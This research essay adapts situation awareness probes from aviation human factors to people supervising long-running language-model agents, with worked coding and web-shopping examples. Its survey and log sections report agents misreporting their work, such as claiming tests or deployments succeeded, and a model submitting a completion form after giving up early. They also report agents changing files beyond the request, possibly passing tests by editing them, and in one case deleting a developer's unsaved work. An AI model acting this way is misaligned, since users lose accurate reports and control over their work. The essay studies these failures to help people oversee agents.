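# Measuring what users know about language-model agents working on long tasks: adapting situation awareness probes

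## Situation awareness probes and what delegation to an agent changes

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a system's current state, what that state means and what will happen next. The phrase comes from military flying, where pilots used it for their picture of a fight, which some kept better than others. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, adopted it in the 1980s, first for cockpits and later for air traffic control, nuclear control rooms and anaesthesia. One way to measure it is with a situation awareness probe, a question about the state of the system at a given moment, such as which of two aircraft is lower or which pump has stopped. The researcher scores the response against a known correct answer.

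People now delegate whole software and web tasks to language models and do something else while the models work. They remain responsible for the result, and it is unclear how much they know at any given moment about what the model is doing. Situation awareness probes could help measure this, but researchers designed them for operators sitting in front of a simulator, and much of the method depends on that setup.

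### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) still uses her 1988 wording. The definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, illustrate the levels with an air traffic controller, who perceives each aircraft's identity and position, comprehends where each is heading and what the weather implies, and projects whether two courses will cross.

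Suppose a user has asked an agent to move an online shop's payment code to a new library. At level 1, the user knows that the agent has changed fourteen files and that two tests fail. At level 2, the user understands that both failing tests cover refunds, so if someone released the code now, the shop could take money but not return it. At level 3, the user expects the agent to rewrite the refund module next, and expects this to break the accounting export that reads from it.

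A person can be good at one level of situation awareness and poor at another. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) describe their pilot study with chess players. Comprehension of the current position separated masters and intermediates from novices, but not from each other. Questions about the future of the game did separate masters from intermediates. By analogy, a user could list every file the agent has touched and still not know where the work is going.

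Situation awareness does not require the user to know everything. Green and colleagues take it to mean holding the information critical to the task at hand, so the right questions depend on the user's goals. They also warn against inferring awareness from results, because good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. The inference is even weaker with an agent, because the agent does the work and may do it well for a user who does not know what happened.

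(AI safety researchers also speak of the "situational awareness" of a model, meaning what the model can work out about its own circumstances, for example that it is under test; that is a different subject from a user's awareness of what a model is doing.)

### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) uses freeze probes, in which the experimenter stops the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, and has the operator answer questions from memory before the simulation resumes. A SAGAT question from Durso and colleagues' study of air traffic controllers might be "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" The score is the share of correct answers. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), edited by Garland and Endsley, Endsley gives rules for using the technique. Operators practise on three to five freezes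 beforehand. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes, so that operators have time to build up a picture of the situation, and freezes are at least a minute apart. Operators should guess when unsure. The experimenter draws the questions for each freeze at random from a battery covering all three levels, because operators who know what the test will cover shift their attention towards it, and their scores then improve only because their focus has changed. Endsley found 30 to 60 answers per question adequate for each design under comparison.

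In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers real-time probes while the task continues and the displays stay on. The main measure is how long the operator takes to answer correctly. Durso and colleagues rang the controller's landline, read out a question such as "Will DAL423 and FDX279 be traffic for each other, yes or no?" (that is, whether the two aircraft would get in each other's way), and timed the reply. In the version that Green and colleagues describe, the operator first gets an alert and takes the question when the workload allows. The controller study used the same questions for SAGAT and SPAM. A controller who can find an aircraft's call sign at once, without having memorised it, gets credit under SPAM but not under SAGAT. SPAM therefore seems a better match for agent users, who can nearly always look something up and rarely have reason to memorise it.

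The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, has no correct answers at all. It is a self-rating: after the task, people judge their own situation on ten seven-point scales. One item from Taylor (1989), in *Situational Awareness Rating Technique*, reads "How changeable is the situation?", with 1 for very stable and 7 for highly unstable. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the scoring rule as

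SART = U − (D − S),

where U is the person's understanding (three items), D the demand on attention (three items, changeability among them) and S the supply of attention (four items).

The formula can give a higher awareness score to a user who has missed an agent's problem than to one who has noticed it, because higher demand ratings lower the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two users both rate understanding at 15 points and supply at 16. One has noticed that the payment work is in trouble, rates the situation as unstable and complex, and gives demand 17 points, for a score of 15 − (17 − 16) = 14. The other has noticed nothing, rates the situation as calm, and gives demand 6 points, for a score of 15 − (6 − 16) = 25. Green and colleagues would use self-ratings only where awareness is not a critical part of the system under test. They rate SAGAT and SPAM higher, on evidence that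 has also been criticized.

### What a delegated run looks like

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The model proposes an action, such as a file edit or a shell command. The tool returns feedback, such as an error message, a test result or a web page, and the model uses it to propose the next action. A run is one agent's work on one delegated task, from the user's instruction to the agent's final report, and it may contain hundreds of these steps. The software around the model can record every message, tool call and tool output in a record called the trace.

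While an agent works, some users approve each action. Others, according to *Agentic Much?*, let the software accept any tool call automatically, either because they are very trusting or because they have taken precautions such as a sandbox and a large test suite. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) says a key advantage of letting agents use tools without human intervention is that developers can tend to them between other tasks. Some agents also let the user interrupt, add guidance and resume, and some developers keep several runs going in parallel. A check-in is any occasion when the user returns to look at a run.

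Many users seem to want it this way. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system that varies how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted one only when something risky or unexpected occurred. Yet twelve of the 21 worried that they were losing their understanding of the codebase, which is close to a complaint about situation awareness. The sample is small and almost all respondents had programmed for eight years or more, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners, who presumably understand less to start with.

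METR, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) cites METR's measurements, in which this 50% time horizon rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. The horizon measures how much work a user can hand over at once, and the agent may take more or less time than that to finish. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR (May 2026) calls readings above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 2026 figure is best read as a rough floor.

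Runs also grow long because agents wait. Maldaner and colleagues built 100 tasks in which the agent must watch a web page until something happens, for instance until a song with a certain word in its lyrics reaches a trending feed. The tasks last ten minutes by default, but real tasks like these could last for days, and the user would have nothing to see for most of that time.

### What the classic method needs and a delegated run lacks

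SAGAT needs a simulator because the experimenter must be able to freeze the whole task. Green and colleagues point out that interrupting a real mission may be disruptive or dangerous. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) also describe the need for freezes as a limit on SAGAT in real-world settings, and they look to brain signals for an alternative. SAGAT can still be used when the machine is autonomous. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people guide a swarm of 20 robots from a tablet and paused the task periodically for SAGAT questions, which was possible because the robots were simulated.

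Pausing an agent for a probe only partly freezes the situation. Many agents will stop on request and resume later, but the world around them keeps changing. Colleagues push commits to the same repository, a login expires, or the payment company takes its test server down for the night. An agent that resumes after ten minutes of questions may face a different situation, in which case the probe has altered the run it was meant to sample.

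The method also needs a known true state. A flight simulator stores the altitude of every aircraft, so answers can be checked against it. Where there is no simulator, Green and colleagues want accurate truth data at least shortly after the event, and they suggest smaller, more constrained exercises to get it. For an agent, the candidate sources are the trace and the environment state, which is what is true of the files, accounts, web pages and services the agent acts on, whether or not the trace shows it. The two can disagree, for example when the trace contains a payment company's confirmation of a new setting but the company's server reversed the change a minute later.

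The agent's own report is an even less reliable source. In Maldaner and colleagues' tests, an agent signalled that it had finished by submitting a form. One configuration of GPT-5.4 passed only 70% of the tasks in which the awaited event never happened, while every other configuration passed 95 to 100%. According to the logs, it gave up early and submitted the form anyway, in one case with a message that it had not found what it was looking for. A user who took the submitted form as proof that the agent had finished the task would have been wrong, and so would a researcher who scored the user's answers against it. Maldaner and colleagues could check what had actually happened because they had built the websites and could query the database behind each one, which few people who delegate real work can do.

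The last requirement is that the operator be present throughout the task. Durso and colleagues' controllers stayed at the desk for the whole of each 30-minute scenario. Endsley's rule about the first three to five minutes assumes that an operator can form a picture in a few minutes and then keeps it up to date. Someone who delegates a four-hour run and checks on it twice, for five minutes each time, is present for about 4% of the run. Of ten random freezes, fewer than one on average would occur while this user was looking at the work. The rest would mostly measure how long ago the user last checked in, so a low score would be almost no evidence about the quality of the agent's display.

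Being present does not guarantee awareness either. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators who sat in front of a fully automated system and monitored it had lower level 2 awareness than those who worked with partial automation or none.

No validated set of probes for users of delegated agents appears to exist as of October 2026, although one in the many recent papers on agent tools would be easy to miss. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), on the oversight of long-running agents, cites Endsley's theory, and *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for monitoring coding agents that work in parallel, cites an earlier paper on situation awareness in human-AI interaction. These citations show interest in the idea, but a usable measure has to meet further requirements. Green and colleagues ask that a measure give similar results when repeated, distinguish high awareness from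 low, and capture awareness rather than something else such as workload.

The National Academies committee holds that existing measures of shared awareness in human teams can carry over to teams of humans and AI systems. That is plausible for the technique of asking and scoring questions, but the questions themselves will not carry over. Green and colleagues insist that each role and system needs its own questions, and that someone must first work out what a person in that role must know, usually through structured interviews with experts. This work was under way for air traffic controllers by the mid-1990s.

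## Which agent states users most need to know

Human factors researchers usually work out what an operator must know through goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced operators to identify their goals, the decisions each goal requires, and what they need to know to make each decision well. These information needs cover all three levels of situation awareness, and each one can become a probe.

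The method starts from goals because operators' daily activities depend on the equipment they happen to have. A ship's pilot may look at the radar twice a minute, but to decide whether to change course, the pilot needs to know how close the other ship will pass. Likewise, a developer may spend a whole check-in scrolling through an agent's messages, but observing this would reveal little about what the developer needs to find out.

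Few people have had time to become experts at supervising agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and the median respondent had used them for 12 months. Interviews with such users are still worth doing, but they will probably miss more than interviews with air traffic controllers who have decades of practice.

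### Working down from the user's goals

Take the user whose agent is moving the online shop's payment code to a new library. That user wants working code for less effort than writing it alone. A full analysis would rest on interviews, but a sketch gives four smaller goals:

- The code should do what the user meant. At a check-in the user decides whether to correct the agent or let it carry on, and so needs to know how the agent has filled the gaps in the instruction.
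- Nothing else should suffer. The user decides whether to stop the agent or take away some of its access. That depends on which files, accounts and services it has changed beyond those the task called for, and on which changes the user can still undo.
- The shop should be able to release the code. The user decides whether to accept it, ask for more testing or throw it away, and needs to know which tests ran, what they cover, and whether the agent made a test pass by editing the test.
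- The user's own time should be well spent. The user decides whether to leave again, answer a question or take over, and needs to know whether the agent is working, stuck or waiting, how far it has got and what it will do next.

Users can be aware of most of this information at all three levels. Suppose the instruction did not mention partial refunds and the agent removed them. A user who knows only that they are gone might think the agent was sensibly tidying up. A user who also realises that the shop's support staff issue partial refunds every day, and who expects the agent to delete the old refund code next, would see the removal differently, because restoring the feature will take much longer once that code is gone.

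A web agent's user has similar goals but needs to know different things. Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy either annual passes or day tickets to an aquarium, whichever would cost the family less. The parent's main decision is whether to let the purchase go through. To decide, they need to know which site each price came from, which dates it applies to, whether the agent guessed any of the figures, and whether the aquarium gives refunds. They will have no file comparison to read or test suite to run afterwards. Timing also matters more, because a developer can usually restore a file, but only the aquarium can reverse the payment.

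### Eight candidate states

The two analyses lead to the same eight states, with differently worded probes.

| State | Probe for the user of the coding agent | Probe for the user of the web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running, stalled or waiting for input | Is the agent working, stuck, or waiting for a reply from you? | Is the agent still searching, finished, or waiting for you to log in? |
| Progress against the goal | Which payment methods already run on the new library? | For which members of the family has the agent found a price? |
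| Assumptions where the instruction was silent | How does the new code handle partial refunds? | Which place of residence do the agent's prices assume? |
| Scope of changes | Which folders besides the payment folder has the agent changed? | What has the agent put in the basket? |
| Irreversible actions and side effects | What has the agent done that you could not undo today? | Has the agent paid for anything or submitted a form? |
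| What was tested and what was not | Which payment methods has no test covered? | Which prices has the agent confirmed on the aquarium's own site? |
| Errors and workarounds | What did the agent do when the test server refused its login? | What did the agent do when it could not find a child's price? |
| Next planned step | Which module will the agent change next? | What will the agent do once it has a total? |

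Probes about assumptions are the hardest to word, because a parent who is asked about residence learns that residence matters. One way to avoid this is to list possible assumptions, including some the agent did not make, and ask the user to pick out the ones it did.

Designers of agent interfaces have arrived at much the same list. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine agents that operate a screen as a person does, and refines a list of design considerations through interviews with eight practitioners. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) presents the same taxonomy, with 21 considerations. These include whether the agent is running, has finished or is waiting for input, what it will do next, how its plan has changed, what risks it brings and how users discover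 its errors.

The team then ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which 20 people used what they believed was a web agent but was in fact a researcher. Participants booked holiday rentals or shopped online in six tasks, some with ambiguous instructions, errors or high stakes. Everything they said about the experience fitted a consideration already in the taxonomy, but this is only mild support for the taxonomy because the coder started from its headings and looked for gaps. In *ADEPTS*, a set of design principles from Meta, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) also recommend that agents show their progress, plans and past actions, but as guidance for designers rather than a finding about users.

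Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and a model adapted from them can help to sort these states. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model from Endsley's levels to describe what an agent's display should convey. Its level 1 covers the agent's status, goals and plans, level 2 its reasoning and constraints, and level 3 its predictions and their uncertainty. Whether the agent is running or stalled, its progress and its next step belong to level 1. Assumptions and workarounds belong to level 2, because they explain how the agent got from the instruction to its actions. Untested parts of the work fit best at level 3, as a source of uncertainty about the result. The model's levels do not always match Endsley's levels for the user's own awareness. An agent's plan is level 1 information in the model, but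 a user who knows the next step is projecting, which is level 3 for Endsley.

Endsley has divided what people need to know when they work with an AI system into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness covers progress, scope, side effects and testing, because they concern the job and its surroundings. Agent awareness covers whether the agent is running, what errors it has met and what it plans next. Waiting for input belongs to teamwork awareness, because the user has to act next. Assumptions could belong there too, because the agent has made a decision that the user might have wanted to make.

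The National Academies committee lists what awareness of an AI system should include: status, assignments, goals, task status, the validity of the underlying data, the system's confidence, its ability to do the task, and its projected actions. The list omits assumptions and side effects, perhaps because the committee's examples are military ones in which an operator gives a system a well-defined assignment. By contrast, an instruction in ordinary language nearly always leaves something out, and an agent with a shell and a browser can act on things that nobody mentioned.

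### Where users' beliefs go wrong

Two large sources show what goes wrong between developers and coding agents. Wu and colleagues ran their survey in August and September 2026, recruiting mainly through LinkedIn and a paid panel. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots, rushed responses and others that failed their checks. All the respondents were current agent users, and they described their habits from memory.

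Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 real coding sessions. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. A second pass discarded claims that the log did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. This method misses problems that developers quietly fixed by hand and problems they never noticed, which are the ones a probe is meant to reveal.

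**Assumptions.** Misunderstood intentions are among the most common problems in both sources. In the survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Fifty-seven percent said agents should pause when an instruction is ambiguous. In the logs, agents misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes. In 44% of those, the agent had filled a gap in the developer's instruction with a plausible assumption. One agent took a request for pagination to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.

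These developers noticed, but it is harder to find out how often users fail to. The best evidence comes from a small experiment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web agent. Each participant had three tasks running at once. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium.

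Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents had their own prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

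Twelve people are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, and the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. Still, the participants were familiar with agents and could open a full record of the run, and any parent could understand the question. Users of longer and more technical runs might well do worse.

Interfaces could display the agent's assumptions, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried in two further studies. In the first, participants used one of three summaries to judge whether the result of a finished run was correct. When the result was wrong, they recognized this 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and one liked that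 the format showed what the agent had been unable to find.

The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with twelve participants. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Showing an assumption on the screen therefore doesn't ensure that users know about it, so researchers who want to measure that awareness have to ask them.

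**Scope and side effects.** Changes beyond the request had led 51% of the surveyed developers to step in, while 35% had done so because an agent was about to modify files it should not touch and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Serious damage appears to be rare in the logs. In 90.5% of episodes the only harm was lost effort or trust. Eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected something outside the project. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. The severity ratings were the least reliable part of the analysis, though, since the language model's label matched the experts' in only 64% of a checked sample.

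Developers worry about such damage even though it is rare. When Wu and colleagues asked where agents should stop and check in, 65% chose the moment before a change to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Yet among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a privileged command or reading secret files, without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agents' actions. Reviewing the code would not reveal an email that the agent sent or a database record that it deleted while writing it. Users may therefore have little evidence for believing that nothing happened outside the project.

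**Testing and completion.** Developers find it hard to know what an agent has finished. Wu and colleagues asked developers how mentally demanding they found ten supervision activities. The three rated most demanding were making sense of code they had not written (59% put it in the top two categories), keeping track of edits spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the result was correct and complete (57%). Developers cannot always rely on agents' own reports, since 41% of those surveyed said they often saw agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

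Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 23% of episodes. Agents said that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed that they had not. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such reports grew as a share of all episodes, even as episodes became less frequent overall. The growth was not statistically reliable within either editor-based or command-line tools alone, so it may partly reflect the spread of command-line agents. Web agents can mislead users in the same way. In the Magentic-UI study, a participant trusted a log that listed more items than the shopping cart held.

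**Status, workarounds and next steps.** There is less evidence about the remaining states. Users often discover workarounds through another state. For example, the aquarium estimate began as a workaround for a missing price and became an assumption in the total. It seems reasonable that people who step away will often be wrong about whether an agent is running, but good measurements of how often this happens are hard to find. Some developers clearly care about elapsed time. Among those who had stepped in because a run was using too much time or budget, 63% wanted the agent to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. A user who is about to leave for two hours may not need to know which file comes next, as long as the agent will not do anything drastic with it.

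### A rule for ranking the states

A user who looks in for five minutes will not answer eight questions and then their follow-ups, so a researcher has to choose. One simple rule is to multiply three quantities:

value of a probe topic = *w* × *c* × *L*

Here *w* is the chance that the user's belief about the state is wrong, *c* is the chance that a user who learned the truth would act differently, and *L* is the loss that acting now would avoid, compared with finding out when the run ends. The product is the average loss that correcting the user would avoid. This is a simplification because it treats beliefs as either right or wrong and considers each state on its own.

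The numbers below are invented. They concern the payment code two hours into a four-hour run, with losses in hours of the user's work.

| State | *w* | *c* | *L* (hours) | Product (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions and side effects | 0.05 | 0.9 | 40 | 1.80 |
| Assumptions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Running, stalled or waiting | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Next planned step | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.07 |

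The side effect might be that the agent has been running its tests on the live payment account and sending test refunds to real customers. This probably has not happened, so the user is unlikely to be wrong about it, but a user who learned that it had would almost certainly stop the agent. The user is much more likely to miss the assumption about partial refunds, which is also much easier to fix. The next step comes last because, although the user is most often wrong about it, knowing it would rarely change anything.

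*L* covers only the loss that the user can still prevent. Refunds that have already gone out may be lost whatever the user does, so the 40 hours cover only the refunds that would follow. Knowing about an irreversible action is therefore worth more before it happens than after, and this timing can change the ranking. Suppose the agent's next planned step is to switch the live shop over to the new code. If the chance of a wrong belief stays at 0.7, the chance of acting on the truth rises to 0.8 and the avoidable loss rises to 20 hours, the product is 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 hours, and the next step moves from last place to first.

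The ranking is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of a wrong belief about side effects were 2.5% instead of 5%, side effects would only tie with assumptions. The 0.07% from the coding logs does not help much, because it is a share of the problems that developers noticed and complained about, while the rule uses the chance that a user has missed a problem at a given check-in.

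Researchers can start with guesses and improve them with a pilot study. Probes measure the chance of a wrong belief, so researchers can ask a few users about all eight states and replace those guesses with error rates. To estimate the chance of a changed decision, they can tell users the true state and ask what they would do or, better, watch what they do. Someone who knows what repairs cost has to estimate the avoidable loss.

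A highly ranked state does not always make a useful probe. Suppose the 5% comes from a 10% chance that a side effect has happened and a 50% chance that the user missed it. If a researcher asked 40 users of ordinary runs about side effects, about two would answer wrongly. Most of the others would correctly say that nothing had happened, whether or not they had checked, so the scores would hardly differ between a good display and a poor one. If the researcher arranged for the side effect to happen in every run, about 20 of the 40 would be wrong, and a better display could noticeably reduce that number.

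Learning the truth can also make things worse. A user who finds out that the agent has taken an odd route may stop a run that would have succeeded, which makes *L* negative. States also overlap, so a researcher who follows the table strictly could end up with four questions that all depend on one fact. For example, someone who knows that the agent is waiting for a password already knows why there has been no progress, so a probe about progress adds little.

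### Different users and different tasks

People need to know different things, which is a serious objection to any such ranking. The National Academies committee makes a similar point about human teams, whose members each need the awareness their own responsibilities require. One of the twelve people whom Liang and colleagues interviewed about designing agents said that "everybody wants something different". In the Magentic-UI study, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted three different calculations: the average, the maximum and weekends only. The agent's assumption about the daily price would matter much more to a parent who goes only at weekends than to one who would be happy with a rough average.

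In the survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. The autonomy developers give an agent is probably related to how much information they need about it, though the two are not the same, so information needs may depend more on the developer than on the type of work. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error and any tendency of particular developers to treat particular activities differently, so these results don't show that the type of work hardly matters.

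The objection shows that no fixed order of states suits every user. It is a weaker objection to the rule, because *w*, *c* and *L* are supposed to vary. Suppose a second user gives an agent the same payment task in a sandbox with no access to the live account. The chance that this user has missed a harmful side effect might be 0.2%, so the product falls to 0.002 × 0.9 × 40 = 0.07 hours, or about four minutes. Assumptions now rank first among the same states.

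The mix of problems also differs by type of tool. Tang and colleagues found that violations of an explicit instruction made up 49% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32% in editor sessions, while faulty code made up 8% in command-line sessions and 23% in editor sessions. It would make sense to ask users of command-line agents more about whether the agent has kept within its limits, although the two groups also differed in their agents and tasks.

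Scores are hard to compare if each user gets the questions that matter most to that user. Two users could both score 70% by knowing different things, so comparing their scores gives little evidence about which display works better. A reasonable compromise is to rank the states for each kind of task and tool before the study begins, and ask everyone in the same category about the same states. The researcher can then report a score for each state as well as the total, so that a reader who cares mostly about side effects can look at those scores.

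A ranking based on users' preferences leans towards problems they have already seen. In the survey, 66% of developers who had stepped in over a misunderstood task wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Similarly, 59% of developers who had stepped in over changes beyond the request wanted a check-in when the agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others. Most participants in the aquarium task never found out that residency affected the price, so they would have had no reason to mention it in an interview. A goal-directed task analysis that relies on interviews alone would miss it, so the analyst should also look through finished runs for decisions that users did not know the agent had made.

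## When to ask if the work cannot be frozen

After choosing which states to ask about, researchers have to decide when to ask. SAGAT settles this by freezing the task at a moment the operator cannot predict, so the true state stays fixed while the operator answers from memory. In a delegated run, researchers can only partly meet each of these three conditions.

The true state is the hardest part to freeze, because software can pause the agent but not the rest of the world. Researchers don't need to freeze the state if they have a record of it. Miles, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Situation Awareness Probe Questions for Predicting Air-Traffic-Management Performance*, questioned student air traffic controllers while simulated traffic kept moving, and later compared each answer with a recording of the airspace at the time of the question.

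The state may still change before the user answers. If a state changes at random *r* times a minute on average, the chance that it changes at least once during *t* minutes of questions is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

Six questions at 12 seconds each take 1.2 minutes. If the agent switches between working, stuck and waiting once every ten minutes on average, there is an 11% chance that it switches during the questions. If its assumption about how to treat partial refunds changes once every four hours on average, the chance that it changes during the questions is 0.5%. Freezing the agent therefore matters for questions about its status but hardly at all for those about its assumptions. Asking about status first, when only 12 seconds have passed, cuts the 11% to 2%.

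Researchers can easily hide the agent's window, but they will find it hard to hide everything else, such as the repository on a developer's second screen. Software can easily make the timing unpredictable by picking a random moment, but the user will usually be away from the agent then. Researchers can choose among five substitutes for the freeze, each of which lacks a different part of it.

### Hiding the display while the agent works on

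At the chosen moment, the software notes the time, covers the agent's window, shows a few questions one after another, and uncovers the window again. The agent keeps working throughout. The score measures what the user remembers and understands about the run without looking at the window.

In *Evaluating probe techniques and a situated theory of situation awareness*, Chiappe, Morgan and colleagues (2016) ran experiments in air traffic control. The first two separately varied whether the radar stayed visible during questions and whether the traffic stopped. The second also varied how many aircraft carried tools from NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic control, and all the techniques detected the resulting differences in awareness equally well. Techniques that paused the traffic interfered least with workload and performance. Hiding the radar made participants worse at answering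 questions about specific information, but not general information.

In a third experiment, the traffic kept moving and the radar stayed visible while the researchers tracked participants' eyes. Participants were more likely to look at the radar when answering specific or low-priority questions than general or high-priority ones. This fits the theory that people rely on a display for details and remember the general picture. By the same logic, a developer who cannot name the fourteen changed files but knows that refunds are broken may be well informed. A probe with the display hidden should therefore mostly ask about general or high-priority information, such as whether refunds work.

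There is probably less reason to pause the work for questions with agent users than with air traffic controllers. A controller who answers questions while traffic moves is doing two jobs at once. An agent user has handed over the moment-to-moment work, so the questions usually compete with some other task, which pausing the agent does not interrupt.

The user cannot supervise the agent while the display is hidden. If the agent reaches the aquarium's payment page during that time, the parent cannot stop it. The researcher can leave a stop button uncovered and have the software hold back any payment, deletion or message until the window returns, though delaying these actions partly pauses the work. Keeping the interruption short also helps. In the SAGAT condition of Durso and colleagues' study, a laptop beeped, the controller turned away from the radar to read a single question, pressed a key,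 and went back to work.

The method fails if the user can see the work some other way. A researcher can lock down a laboratory computer, but a developer at home may glance at the repository on a phone, and the software would record the answer as if it came from memory.

### Pausing the agent between steps

A software agent is easy to pause because the model computes nothing between requests from the software that runs the agent. Most of what the model needs to continue is text in the next request, so the software can hold that request for a minute or a day and the model will continue from the same text. Any sign of the delay comes from the environment, such as a later time in a log or a changed page. If an agent runs several helpers in parallel, the software has to stop each of them.

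The environment has no such gaps. Websites, other people and jobs the agent has already started all continue. For example, a database update may be half done when the user answers questions about it and complete when the user returns to the work.

Pauses can also make the task run out of time. Suppose a website logs visitors out after 15 minutes without activity, the agent last used the site six minutes ago, and it will need two minutes of work before it contacts the site again. The researcher then has at most 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 minutes for questions. Pauses also reduce the time left before a deadline. If the parent wants to buy before a price rise at five o'clock, four five-minute pauses leave 20 fewer minutes to do so. The researcher should log every pause and check whether it made the next step fail, since otherwise the study may record errors that the study itself caused.

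A less obvious problem is that the software usually has to wait for the current step to finish before it can pause. In a task with 60 steps, 59 might take 20 seconds each while one, running the full test suite, takes 20 minutes. The test run would then take up about half the total time, so about half of randomly timed pause requests would arrive during it. The software would postpone those questions until the tests finished, and users would have to answer before they could read the new results. Their scores on questions about testing would therefore understate their awareness over the whole task. The researcher can avoid this by asking during the long step and scoring the answers against the state at that moment.

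Some agents already stop for the user. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on making sense of long agent runs, mentions the action guards in Magentic-UI, which make the agent ask for approval before certain actions. A researcher could ask a question just before the approval request appears, which would add almost no time. But these moments are not random, because the agent stops when the next action may be risky. A user who has just answered a question about that action may also be more careful with the approval.

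Researchers can get close to a true freeze by running everything on a virtual machine, with copies of the websites and nobody else involved. They can also save a checkpoint and repeat the run from it later. But this setup leaves out the outside events that make real delegation hard to follow.

### Asking in real time with the displays open

Response times under SPAM reflect both what users already know and how quickly the display lets them find the rest.

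Miles and colleagues used a procedure that would transfer fairly directly. They analysed data from 71 students in a radar internship who managed traffic in scenarios of 40 to 50 minutes. Starting four minutes in, a touch screen beside the radar displayed a prompt every three minutes asking whether the student was ready for a question. Students accepted only when their workload allowed. If a student did not accept within a minute, the prompt disappeared and came back two minutes later, to keep the three-minute interval. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements.

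The students answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, and the researchers analysed response times for those answers only. Average response times ranged from 9 to 14 seconds across question types. Questions about distances took longest, presumably because the students had to search the radar, and questions about low-priority matters took the least time, probably because they were simple. Since response time depends heavily on the question, anyone comparing two displays should use the same questions for both.

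Using only correct answers also leaves gaps in the data. Miles and colleagues' main analysis excluded 32 of the 71 students because they had no usable answer in at least one of nine categories. Users who check on an agent for five minutes will answer far fewer questions than these students did, so a researcher who wants response times for each state will need many users or few states.

Evidence is mixed on how much the questions interfere with the task. Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008), in *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques*, used SART, SAGAT and SPAM in a simple air traffic control task. Response times predicted performance better than accuracy did, but performance fell when participants had to answer questions during the task. When a user has delegated a run, the questions may hurt their performance on whatever else they are doing, so the researcher should measure that too.

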